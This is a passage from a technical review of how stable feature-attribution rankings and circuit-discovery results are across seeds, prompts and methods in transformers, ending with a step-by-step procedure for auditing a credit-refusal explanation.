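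The collapse can change which feature ranks first. Take the vector $(1, 2, 3)$ and let the output be its third normalized entry, 1.22:

| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.82 | 0.61 | 0 |
| The same, with the divisor held constant | −0.41 | −0.82 | 2.45 | 1.22 |

By absolute value, $x_2$ ranks first in the top row and $x_3$ ranks first in the bottom row.

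BERT applies layer normalization directly to the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings. The dot product of that sum with its gradient is therefore almost zero for every token. BERT sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$, so in fp32 the remaining scores are smaller than the rounding errors, and a top-K list based on them may differ between two computers. A program can avoid this by taking the gradient with respect to the normalized embeddings, or by using the norm of the gradient instead of the dot product. An audit record should state where in the network the program took the gradient.

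Attention breaks the sum in another way. For one token, the layer outputs $y = \sum_i p_i x_i$, where a softmax turns match scores $q_i$ into the weights $p_i$. Each match score multiplies two embeddings, so it grows by $\alpha^2$ when the embeddings grow by $\alpha$, and

$$\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=1} = y + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(q, x)$$

with the covariance weighted by $p_i$. Suppose two tokens have the one-number embeddings 1 and 2, and the second token's match scores are 2 and 4. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and the output is 1.88, but gradient times input adds up to 2.30. Ali and colleagues found that the sums and the outputs were almost anticorrelated in a transformer that classified handwritten digits.

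### Modified relevance propagation

Ali and colleagues respond by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. To implement this, a programmer stops the gradient at those two places and then runs ordinary gradient times input. The scores again add up to the output, apart from the effect of biases.

The test of the rankings started with sentences of blank tokens, restored the original tokens in order of score, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On film-review sentences from the SST-2 data set, random order gave 0.664 and gradient times input gave 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, holding only layer normalization's divisor constant gave 0.907, and holding both constant gave 0.908. Layer normalization therefore caused most of the problem in this test.

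Constant attention weights have a cost, since a token then gets no credit for directing attention to other tokens. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance back through the weights as well. If $z_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the matching output and $R_i$ the relevance that arrives there, the input receives

$$z_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

AttnLRP's other rule applies to products, such as an attention weight times a token's value. Gradient times input credits the full product to each factor, which counts it twice. AttnLRP instead credits half to each factor. For layer normalization, AttnLRP uses the same rule as Ali and colleagues.

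Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing tokens from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and taking the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the version with constant attention weights scored 7.85. Gradient times input scored 0.18, little better than random order at −0.07, and SmoothGrad scored −2.22.

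"Relevance propagation" names a family of methods that can rank tokens differently. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied special rules inside the attention blocks but not to the activation functions elsewhere. *HiLRP* (2026) divides relevance evenly between the factors of a product, as AttnLRP does, but holds the softmax denominator constant.

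None of these rules makes explanations agree across seeds, because they fix the total attribution but not how the network divides it among the inputs. If two words receive 0.6 and 0.4 of the output in one network but 0.4 and 0.6 in a retrained network, both explanations add up correctly, but the top word differs.

### Early seed studies on small encoders

The first seed studies of transformers used encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once. A small added network, called a classification head, then assigns the text to a class. These encoders have roughly a hundred million parameters, far fewer than current language models.

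Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT twice from different initializations on each of four sentiment data sets. They compared the two models' scores by Pearson correlation:

| Data | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Relevance propagation | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (film reviews, single sentences) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
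| SemEval (tweets) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Yelp (long restaurant reviews) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Wu and Ong conclude that initialization has a limited effect, which is larger for long texts. But they used only two models per data set, and Pearson correlation can be high even when the top words differ. Some of the agreement may also depend little on the particular text, since the scores of words shared across the four data sets correlated strongly even between models fine-tuned on different data.

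Attention tracing, which passes relevance back through the attention weights alone, was fairly reproducible but not faithful. Its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 across seeds, yet deleting the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy hardly more than deleting random words.

Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found a similar problem with gradients. They used BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with a different pretraining recipe) and a smaller, distilled version of each, on four data sets. For every combination they trained two classifiers that started from the same pretrained encoder but had different initial weights in the head. They also made a copy of the first classifier with an untrained head. They compared the top 25% of tokens by the Jaccard index, using only texts on which both networks predicted the same class. The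 averages over all 16 combinations were:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Random sets would have an index of about 0.14. An index of 0.68 corresponds to an overlap of at most 0.81. As the two columns show, however, the plain gradient's top tokens agreed equally well with those of a classifier whose head was untrained. Part of this agreement is expected, because the untrained copy keeps the first classifier's encoder. Even so, the gradient's ranking evidently depends much more on the encoder and the text than on what the head has learned. KernelSHAP was about as reproducible, but its top tokens differed clearly between the trained and untrained heads.

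KernelSHAP was also more faithful. On long film reviews, Zafar and colleagues replaced BERT's tokens in order of score until the prediction changed. This took 10% of the tokens with KernelSHAP, 46% with the plain gradient and 58% in random order.

The index also varied with the architecture. With Integrated Gradients, the average across the four data sets was 0.53 for BERT compared with 0.74 for its distilled version, and 0.40 for RoBERTa compared with 0.59 for its distilled version. The distilled models have half as many layers, so these results fit Woerl and colleagues' finding that seed noise in image networks grows with depth.

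Both studies reused the same pretrained weights. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* instead took ten models from MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models pretrained separately from different initial weights, and fine-tuned each on SST-2. It compared gradient methods with a new method called ALTI. In each layer, ALTI splits a token's output vector into one part per input token and assigns more credit to parts closer to the full vector. It then multiplies the layers' credit tables together to trace the final vector back to the original tokens.

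ALTI's scores agreed more closely across the ten models than those of the gradient methods, both in the Jaccard index of the top 25% and in Spearman correlation, though the study gives these results only as charts. ALTI was also more faithful in deletion tests. However, it does not use the classification head, so it gives the same scores for every class. Some of its stability may come from this omission, since the head varies with the seed.

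Caraker and colleagues compared how attributions ranked neighbouring tokens across five models fine-tuned on SST-2, and classed 14.5% of neighbouring pairs as unstable. They attribute this to correlation between neighbours, as in "very good", on the grounds that the percentage was the same after one and three passes through the data. Two small experiments are weak evidence for that explanation. When they instead added random noise to all the weights, 88% of pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That noise was about twenty times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so the 14.5% is a better estimate of the instability caused by retraining.

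### Two hundred fine-tuned models per task

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used many more seeds and chose tasks simple enough to show where instability comes from. They fine-tuned 200 models on each data set, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT, a similar model, for French. The seed determined the order of the training texts, the neurons that dropout switched off and the initial weights of the classification head, while the pretrained weights stayed the same.

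From each set of 200 models, they selected those whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and they explained only texts to which all the selected models gave the same label. This removes two ordinary reasons for explanations to differ, but the results provide little evidence about texts on which retrained models disagree. They explained each prediction by relevance propagation. To measure stability, they correlated each model's explanation with the mean explanation of the other selected models, then averaged the correlations.

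The first data set had 10,000 sentences of ten words. One class always contained the name "John", and the other had "James" in its place. The 100 selected models classified every test sentence correctly. For the 80 sentences that Loncour and colleagues examined, stability was nearly perfect, and only the name received a high score. When they repeated the experiment with the words of every sentence shuffled, stability was slightly lower, and the difference was significant for all but one sentence. They suggest that the models learn small, irrelevant relations between words, which then show up in the relevance propagation scores.

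Two explanations can correlate almost perfectly yet agree only on the top-ranked word. Suppose the name scores 1 in every model and the other nine words score 0 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two models' explanations then correlate at about 0.98. The name ranks first in both, but noise determines the other two words in each top-three list. The lists therefore share only 48% of their words on average, so for these sentences only the top-ranked word is reproducible.

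In the second data set, Loncour and colleagues kept "John" in one class and replaced "James" with a random word in the other. The models could still classify perfectly, but they could recognise the second class only by the absence of "John". Relevance propagation can only score words that are present, so it had no decisive word to highlight. Stability for this class fell to about 0.7, on a scale where random explanations would score about 0.

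If each explanation is a shared list of scores plus independent noise, 0.7 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models' explanations. Even that may overstate how much the models agree about a particular sentence, because the highest average scores went to words at the beginning and end and around the replaced word, a pattern that could be much the same in every sentence. All the sentences had ten words, so correlating the explanations of different sentences position by position could test this.

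The real tasks were to distinguish astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and French news reports from opinion articles. The models reached 99.8% accuracy on the abstracts and about 96% on the articles. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and also between the two classes of articles. Loncour and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary, since recognising an opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. But the articles were also more than twice as long, in a different language, and classified with a different pretrained model, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

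Of the three influences studied, the task had the largest effect on stability, followed by the class and then word order. A stability figure from one task is therefore a poor estimate for another, even with the same model and method.

### Speech and the choice of unit

In speech, the natural features are far smaller than words. A recording at the usual rate has 16,000 values per second, and neighbouring values carry almost the same information. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned the speech transformer wav2vec2-base with nine seeds for each task. The tasks were to recognise the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the action, object and location in a spoken command. The models were at least 99% accurate on every task.

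Shen and colleagues measured how much the top 20% of features overlapped in each of the 36 pairs of models, where chance would give an overlap of about 0.2. They explained each recording as a raw waveform, a spectrogram (which shows the strength of each frequency over time), and embeddings from the model's first layers, which they froze during fine-tuning. Typical overlaps were below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. The highest typical overlap was about 0.7, for Integrated Gradients on embeddings in the gender task, though overlap varied widely between pairs. LIME, which changed the sound in 10-millisecond steps, was usually barely above chance.

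Shen and colleagues summed the scores over 20-millisecond frames and then averaged them over whole words, but this didn't improve agreement in general. For spoken commands, no method exceeded 0.6. Grouping features tends to widen margins and average out noise, but these scores were signed, so positive and negative values within a word could cancel, and errors shared by neighbouring values do not average out.

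Agreement on the command tasks rose well above the level reached by averaging when LIME and feature ablation (which replaces part of the input and records how the output changes) acted on one whole word of the recording at a time. Agreement was lower on the location task than on the other two, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location. For gender and speaker, Shen and colleagues found no combination of method and input that was consistently reliable. A voice is recognisable throughout a recording, so different models can rely on different parts.

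A word-level score that averages thousands of derivatives estimates the effect of tiny changes to the word's embedding, while an ablation score measures the effect of removing the word.

### Image patches

A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has 768 colour values, and a linear layer turns them into an embedding. If $u$ is the list of colour values, $W$ the layer's weights and $g$ the gradient at the embedding, then

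$$u \cdot (W^\top g) = (Wu) \cdot g$$

Summing gradient times input over a patch's pixels therefore gives the same score as the dot product at the patch's embedding, provided the program leaves out the bias and the position embedding. With 196 scores instead of 150,528, the margins between scores should be wider and sampling should take less computation. In the ImageNet noise tests described earlier, Integrated Gradients was indeed more stable for this transformer than for the convolutional networks.

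Achtibat and colleagues report that attributions are visibly noisy in vision transformers but not in language models. They recommend the $\gamma$-rule for vision transformers, which gives extra weight to positive contributions when a linear layer passes relevance back. Suppose contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to a neuron's total of 0.1. The basic rule passes back 5 and −4.9. With $\gamma = 1$, positive contributions count double, and the neuron passes back about 0.2 and −0.1. This keeps large scores of opposite sign from building up from layer to layer.

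On ImageNet, the $\gamma$-rule raised the faithfulness score of the version with constant attention weights from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19, so how linear layers were treated mattered far more than how attention was treated. Achtibat and colleagues call the choice of $\gamma$ crucial, so it is another setting to record. Faithfulness scores do not show whether two vision transformers trained from different seeds would highlight the same patches.

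### Models that generate text

A decoder language model such as LLaMA writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction with its own attribution. An answer of 200 tokens to a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 200,000 scores for the prompt alone, plus 19,900 for the effect of earlier answer tokens on later ones. To get one list, a program can explain the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

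$$\nabla_x \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_x \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Signed scores add up in this way, but their absolute values don't. Suppose three prompt tokens score (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the first token of a two-token answer and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) for the second. The signed sums are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so the second prompt token ranks highest. The sums of absolute values are (1.0, 0.6, 0.2), so the first prompt token ranks highest.

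Two models may also write different answers to the same prompt, which leaves no shared prediction to explain. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* found that even a single model's answers often differ when it is run in different number formats. A fair comparison requires giving both models the same fixed answer and explaining the probability each assigns to it.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports a small test that found unstable attributions in large decoders, though it used perturbations instead of gradients. The test added one unimportant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Meta's LLaMA 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, which are also several generations old.

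None of the seed studies above compares large language models pretrained independently by the same recipe. Such comparisons are hard to make because pretraining a large model can take months, and developers rarely repeat it just to change the seed. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less computing, but the copies inherit the same pretrained weights. Comparing their attributions shows how much the last step of training matters, but the attributions may agree far more than those of models trained separately from the start.

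### Which conditions gave high agreement

Explanations agreed best when one word decided the class, as with "John" or the word for an action in a spoken command. Such a word has a wide margin over all others, and a model that ignored it would get the answer wrong, so accurate models can differ little in which words they rely on. They can differ much more on a film review with six words of praise. Zafar and colleagues suggest such redundancy as one cause of the disagreement they found, and it would also explain the poor results for speaker and gender.

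Attributions were most reliable for whole words, provided the method removed or replaced the word itself. Gradient methods also sometimes gave consistent results, especially on short texts and among models with the same pretrained encoder. An auditor using gradient methods should also compare the trained classifier with a copy that has an untrained head. If the top tokens hardly change, their agreement across seeds is not evidence that those tokens explain the classifier's decision.

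## Top-K selection of internal components in language models

Token attributions show which words affect a language model's output, but not which parts of the model produce it. To find those parts, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, use much the same gradient calculations to score the connections inside the model. They keep the highest-scoring connections, essentially a top-K set, and call the result a circuit.

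### Edge attribution patching

In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP (the feed-forward block that follows an attention layer) adds its output to a running sum that all later components take as input. An edge is the contribution of one component to the input of a later one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model that many of these studies use.

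To score an edge, a researcher needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. The first could be "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a ring to", which "Anna" correctly completes. In the second prompt, a third name replaces the second "Ben". The output measure $M$ could be the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben". Activation patching reruns the first prompt with one edge's value taken from the second prompt, and records the change in $M$. This measures the effect exactly but requires a separate run for every edge.

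Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. If an edge carries the values $a_e$ on the first prompt and $a'_e$ on the second, its score is

$$\hat S_e = \nabla_{a_e} M \cdot (a'_e - a_e)$$

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*) note that this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula is gradient times input with a second prompt, instead of zero, as the baseline. It is exact only if $M$ changes linearly with $a_e$.

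Suppose $M = 5a_1 + a_2^2$, and the two edges carry the values $(1, 2)$ on the first prompt and $(0, 0)$ on the second. The gradient on the first prompt is $(5, 4)$.

| Method | Score of edge 1 | Score of edge 2 | Top edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −5 | −4 | 1 |
| EAP | −5 | −8 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | −5 | −4 | 1 |

EAP-IG replaces the gradient in the EAP formula with its average over small steps from one prompt to the other, as in Integrated Gradients. In the example, the gradient for edge 2 falls from 4 to 0 and averages 2, which gives the exact effect.

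A program then averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keeps the $K$ edges with the largest absolute averages. It usually also deletes edges that no longer connect to anything, so a circuit can end up with fewer than $K$ edges.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much such circuits change. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to name the right person, as in the example with Anna and Ben, to choose a singular or plural verb, and to complete a span of years with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, each as large as the original set and drawn with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. In separate series they generated new data sets or paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard indices between pairs of circuits were:

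| Task and model | Edges in a typical circuit | Bootstrap samples | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
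| Verbs, Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verbs, Llama-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The overall bootstrap average is 0.56. It falls to 0.50 without GPT-2 small on verbs, whose perfect score seems to come from circuits with a single edge. Both averages are far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges out of 32,491 would almost never share an edge.

Bootstrap samples gave less agreement than new data sets, which is odd because the two should have about the same sampling error if they are equally large. The experiments probably differed in some other way. For Llama on the names task, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap series but on only 15% with new data sets. Llama's low bootstrap agreement may therefore be partly due to circuits that were too small to do the task.

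Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing one in a 100-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.98.

Exact patching does not remove the variation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. This variation is not in itself an error, since an edge can matter more for some prompts than others, but it makes the average over a finite sample uncertain. Suppose the edges on either side of the cut-off have average effects of 0.020 and 0.019 and vary independently. If each standard deviation equals the mean, two samples of 100 prompts rank the edges in different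 orders 46% of the time. If each is half the mean, this happens 36% of the time.

The method's settings also affect which edges are selected. For the years task on Llama-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG, which differed in how they averaged scores and replaced activations, found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three. The two circuits reproduced the model's predictions about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and the settings together to produce 330 circuits for the same task. Only 464 edges appeared in any of these circuits. The most common edge appeared in 92% of them and the fiftieth in 49%, so a core of edges recurred often, but most of the 464 appeared in fewer than half of the circuits.

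### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

Wu and colleagues separate the variation from resampled prompts from two other kinds, and propose a new score to reduce it. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, although an activation may move a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

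$$\sum_k \nabla_{a_e} M(x^k) \cdot \big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^k\big)$$

This quantity is called conductance. Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG can misrank edges with an example of two edges whose effects on the output add up. Over three equal parts of the path, the first edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while its gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 2/3, which is also its conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The second edge's activation rises by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods give it the correct score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although the second has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues print EAP-IG scores three times as large, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same. Conductance always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up, but the edges of a real transformer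 also interact.

CEAP was tested on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, and the circuits found from each sample were compared in all six pairs. CEAP's circuits agreed with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about equally, depending on the task, the template and the number of edges. These results are shown only in charts, and four samples are few. CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, so the extra agreement did not come from selecting irrelevant edges that happen to be stable.

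Circuits were harder to reproduce across rephrased prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. In one case, the circuits for two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. Both prompts called for a plural verb, but using the first prompt's circuit on the second made the model favour a singular one.

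This seems to conflict with the index of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, but the two studies measured different things. An average over many prompts can be stable if each data set has a similar mix of templates, even when the model processes each template differently. A circuit found from such an average describes the mix and may not describe any single prompt well. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

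They also tested models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. On a task of closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different templates had an average index of 0.31 to 0.34 in models with only sparse weights, compared with about 0.37 in ordinary models. Among the sparse models, agreement between templates rose as more weights were set to zero, but so did agreement between circuits for different tasks. The higher agreement between templates may therefore come from general-purpose edges.

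The third kind of variation is in how well a circuit appears to work on a single prompt. The usual measure divides the circuit's change in $M$ between the two prompts by the full model's change. If the model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the difference is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extreme ratios to such small denominators, so an extreme ratio is poor evidence that a circuit is wrong.

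### Where the first-order estimate fails

More prompts do not correct the approximation error in these estimates, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied for attention heads and neurons. Write $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation and $H$ for the Hessian of $M$ with respect to that activation. Then

$$\text{exact effect} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

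The second term usually accounts for most of the error. In the earlier example, it adds 4 to edge 2's score of −8, giving the exact value of −4.

Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with it (0.04), and using that local curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%. Computing the right term takes one extra backward pass per component. When $\delta$ is large, the program can divide the change into several smaller steps and correct each one.

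They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
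| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

A single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia on the names task, because the change in activation was too large for a second-order formula. On factual recall, every method left most of the error in place.

The correction also improved the top-K sets. On the years task in GPT-2, the estimated top five heads overlapped 70% with the exact top five before correction and 83% after a five-step correction. In the names task, exact patching ranked one head 7th, but the first-order estimate ranked it 27th, outside the known circuit of 20 heads. The correction moved it to 12th.

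Before running any exact patches, a researcher can check the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. This ratio is 4/8, or 0.5, for edge 2 in the example. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio is therefore better for choosing which scores to recompute than for rejecting them. The method would take a lot of computation for edges, since each one needs its own correction and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 144 heads. Zhang and Wang compared their scores with exact patching, so the method's effect on agreement between resampled circuits is still unknown.

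### Misranking that repeats across seeds

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) looked for systematic errors in gradient-based rankings of components, using small transformers trained from scratch. Each transformer had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, for 20 components in total, and learned either to reverse or to sort a sequence of numbers. Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, and compared this ranking with the accuracy lost by replacing each component's output with its average.

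The rankings' Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over nine seeds for reversal but only 0.27 over ten seeds for sorting, where one seed had a correlation of −0.18. In sorting, the gradient ranked 21 of the 40 second-layer heads at least six places too high and 17 of the 40 last-layer heads at least six places too low. It ranked no last-layer head six or more places too high. Because these errors are systematic, averaging the gradient scores over more seeds would make the ranking more reproducible, but it would still place second-layer heads too high.

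Ye also reports that the fourth head of the last layer was undervalued in seven of ten seeds, and suggests that particular heads have stable roles. That is doubtful, because the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so heads with the same number in different seeds don't correspond. With 17 cases spread over four heads, one head could easily reach seven by chance. Circuits generally have the same problem, since an edge between two numbered heads has no obvious counterpart in a retrained model. Researchers must therefore match heads by what they do before computing overlap.

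Removing overvalued heads from the sorting models one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times the predicted damage, although part of that factor comes from removing several heads at once. The heads apparently compensate for each other, which is also a problem for exact patching. For example, if $M = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves $M$ unchanged, but setting both to 0 reduces $M$ to 0, so a top-K set built from individual effects would omit both.

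Unlike EAP, Ye's score measures sensitivity to the weights and does not account for how activations differ between two prompts. The results are a reason for caution about gradient rankings in general, but a study of EAP edges could find a different pattern.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small edits to the set of prompts leave the circuit unchanged. Their program deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs a method such as EAP-IG on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if the edge's selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, with allowance for sampling error, and leaves out edges whose status is uncertain. An edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The guarantee covers up to

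$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

edits. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1.

The formula holds because, with probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ edited prompts and leave the same prompts as without the edits. The edits can therefore change an edge's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$.

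This guarantees only that a majority of runs still select the edge, while *Certified Circuits* claims in its theorem that the decision at threshold $\tau$ stays the same. That claim is too strong. Suppose, for example, that the method selects an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts survives the deletions. With $p = 0.6$, the selection rate is $1 - 0.6^6$, or 95.3%, so the edge passes. Removing one of the six prompts lowers the rate to 92.2%, and the program leaves the edge out, although the guarantee was supposed to cover one edit.

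The procedure may still be useful as a filter. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits reached full accuracy with 13% of the edges on the names task and 1% on the years task, while EAP-IG needed 30% and 4%. When Anani and colleagues reran circuit discovery on shifted data for image networks, the certified circuits usually overlapped more.

Even the weaker majority guarantee covers few edits unless the program deletes most of the prompts. The largest reported radius is 59, which requires deleting at least 98.8% of the prompts on average in each run. A bootstrap sample of a 1,000-prompt data set leaves out about 368 of the prompts, which puts it far outside that radius. Rephrasing every prompt would also put the data set far outside it.

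## Deciding whether an explanation is reproducible enough for an audit

Before testing the bank's refusal letter, an auditor has to settle what the bank wants to prove with the list. The tests described so far check different claims, so the auditor could run all of them and still reach no verdict.

### Which repetition each claim needs

The claim that a network relied on five particular features when it refused an applicant is about one set of weights and one record. To check it, the auditor recomputes the list of features, then repeats the calculation with slight noise added to the record. Retrained networks provide no evidence for or against the claim because they didn't make the decision.

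Testing the claim that "networks built this way rely on these features" requires retraining, and the auditor also has to define "built this way". If the bank collects new records every year, changing only the seed is too narrow a test, because the training data will change too. On the German credit data, Black and colleagues found that leaving out a single training record changed, on average, about half of the top-five list.

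A top-K list cannot show that a network ignores a feature, even if the list is the same on every run. A postcode that never reaches the top five may rank sixth for every applicant, or its gradient may be zero because the output has levelled off. An auditor can test the claim directly by changing only the postcode in a record and checking whether the score changes. If the score changes for even one record, the claim is false. If it doesn't change for any of 299 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change for fewer than 1% of records, given the replacement postcodes tried. Removing the postcode column ensures that the network cannot use it, though other columns may still carry much of the same information.

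### The procedure in order

1. Write down the claim and fix every setting in the record described earlier, from the output to the rule for ties.
2. Choose $K$, the number of repetitions and the pass mark before looking at any repeated list. Someone who chooses $K$ afterwards can look for a cut that happens to fall in a wide gap.
3. Recompute the list on the deployed network. The original seed should reproduce the scores up to rounding, and a sampled method such as SmoothGrad also needs runs with new seeds. If the list changes here, fix the calculation before going on.
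4. Compare the margin with the error. If no score can move by half the margin, the set cannot change. Otherwise, take more samples or treat the features at the boundary as tied.
5. Add noise of a realistic size to the input and recompute.
6. Retrain with new seeds if the claim is about networks of this kind.
7. Report how often each feature made the list, including features that the letter left out, and report ties as ties.

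In step 5, the auditor should base the size of the noise on how the bank collects its data. Rounding changes an income by at most 50 dollars, but an account balance can change by hundreds of dollars within a month. A category such as homeownership can't change by a small amount, so a program should either switch it to another plausible value or leave it alone. The auditor should exclude any copy for which the noise reverses the decision, and report how many were excluded. In step 6, the auditor should also exclude retrained networks that would have approved the loan, and report their number.

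For the bank's letter, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Score | Recomputed lists (of 59) | Lists with monthly swings in income and balances (of 59) | Lists from retrained networks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan's duration | 0.52 | 59 | 59 | 18 |
| Loan's size | 0.44 | 59 | 59 | 13 |
| Current account | 0.39 | 59 | 59 | 7 |
| Age | 0.35 | 59 | 58 | 9 |
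| Years in present job | 0.31 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Savings (not in the letter) | 0.30 | 0 | 19 | 15 |

The first four features are reproducible for the deployed network. Years in the present job and savings are too close to rank one above the other, so the letter should either name both or stop at four. Savings was on the list for 15 of the 20 retrained networks, but this does not make it a reason for the refusal.

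### How many retrained networks are enough

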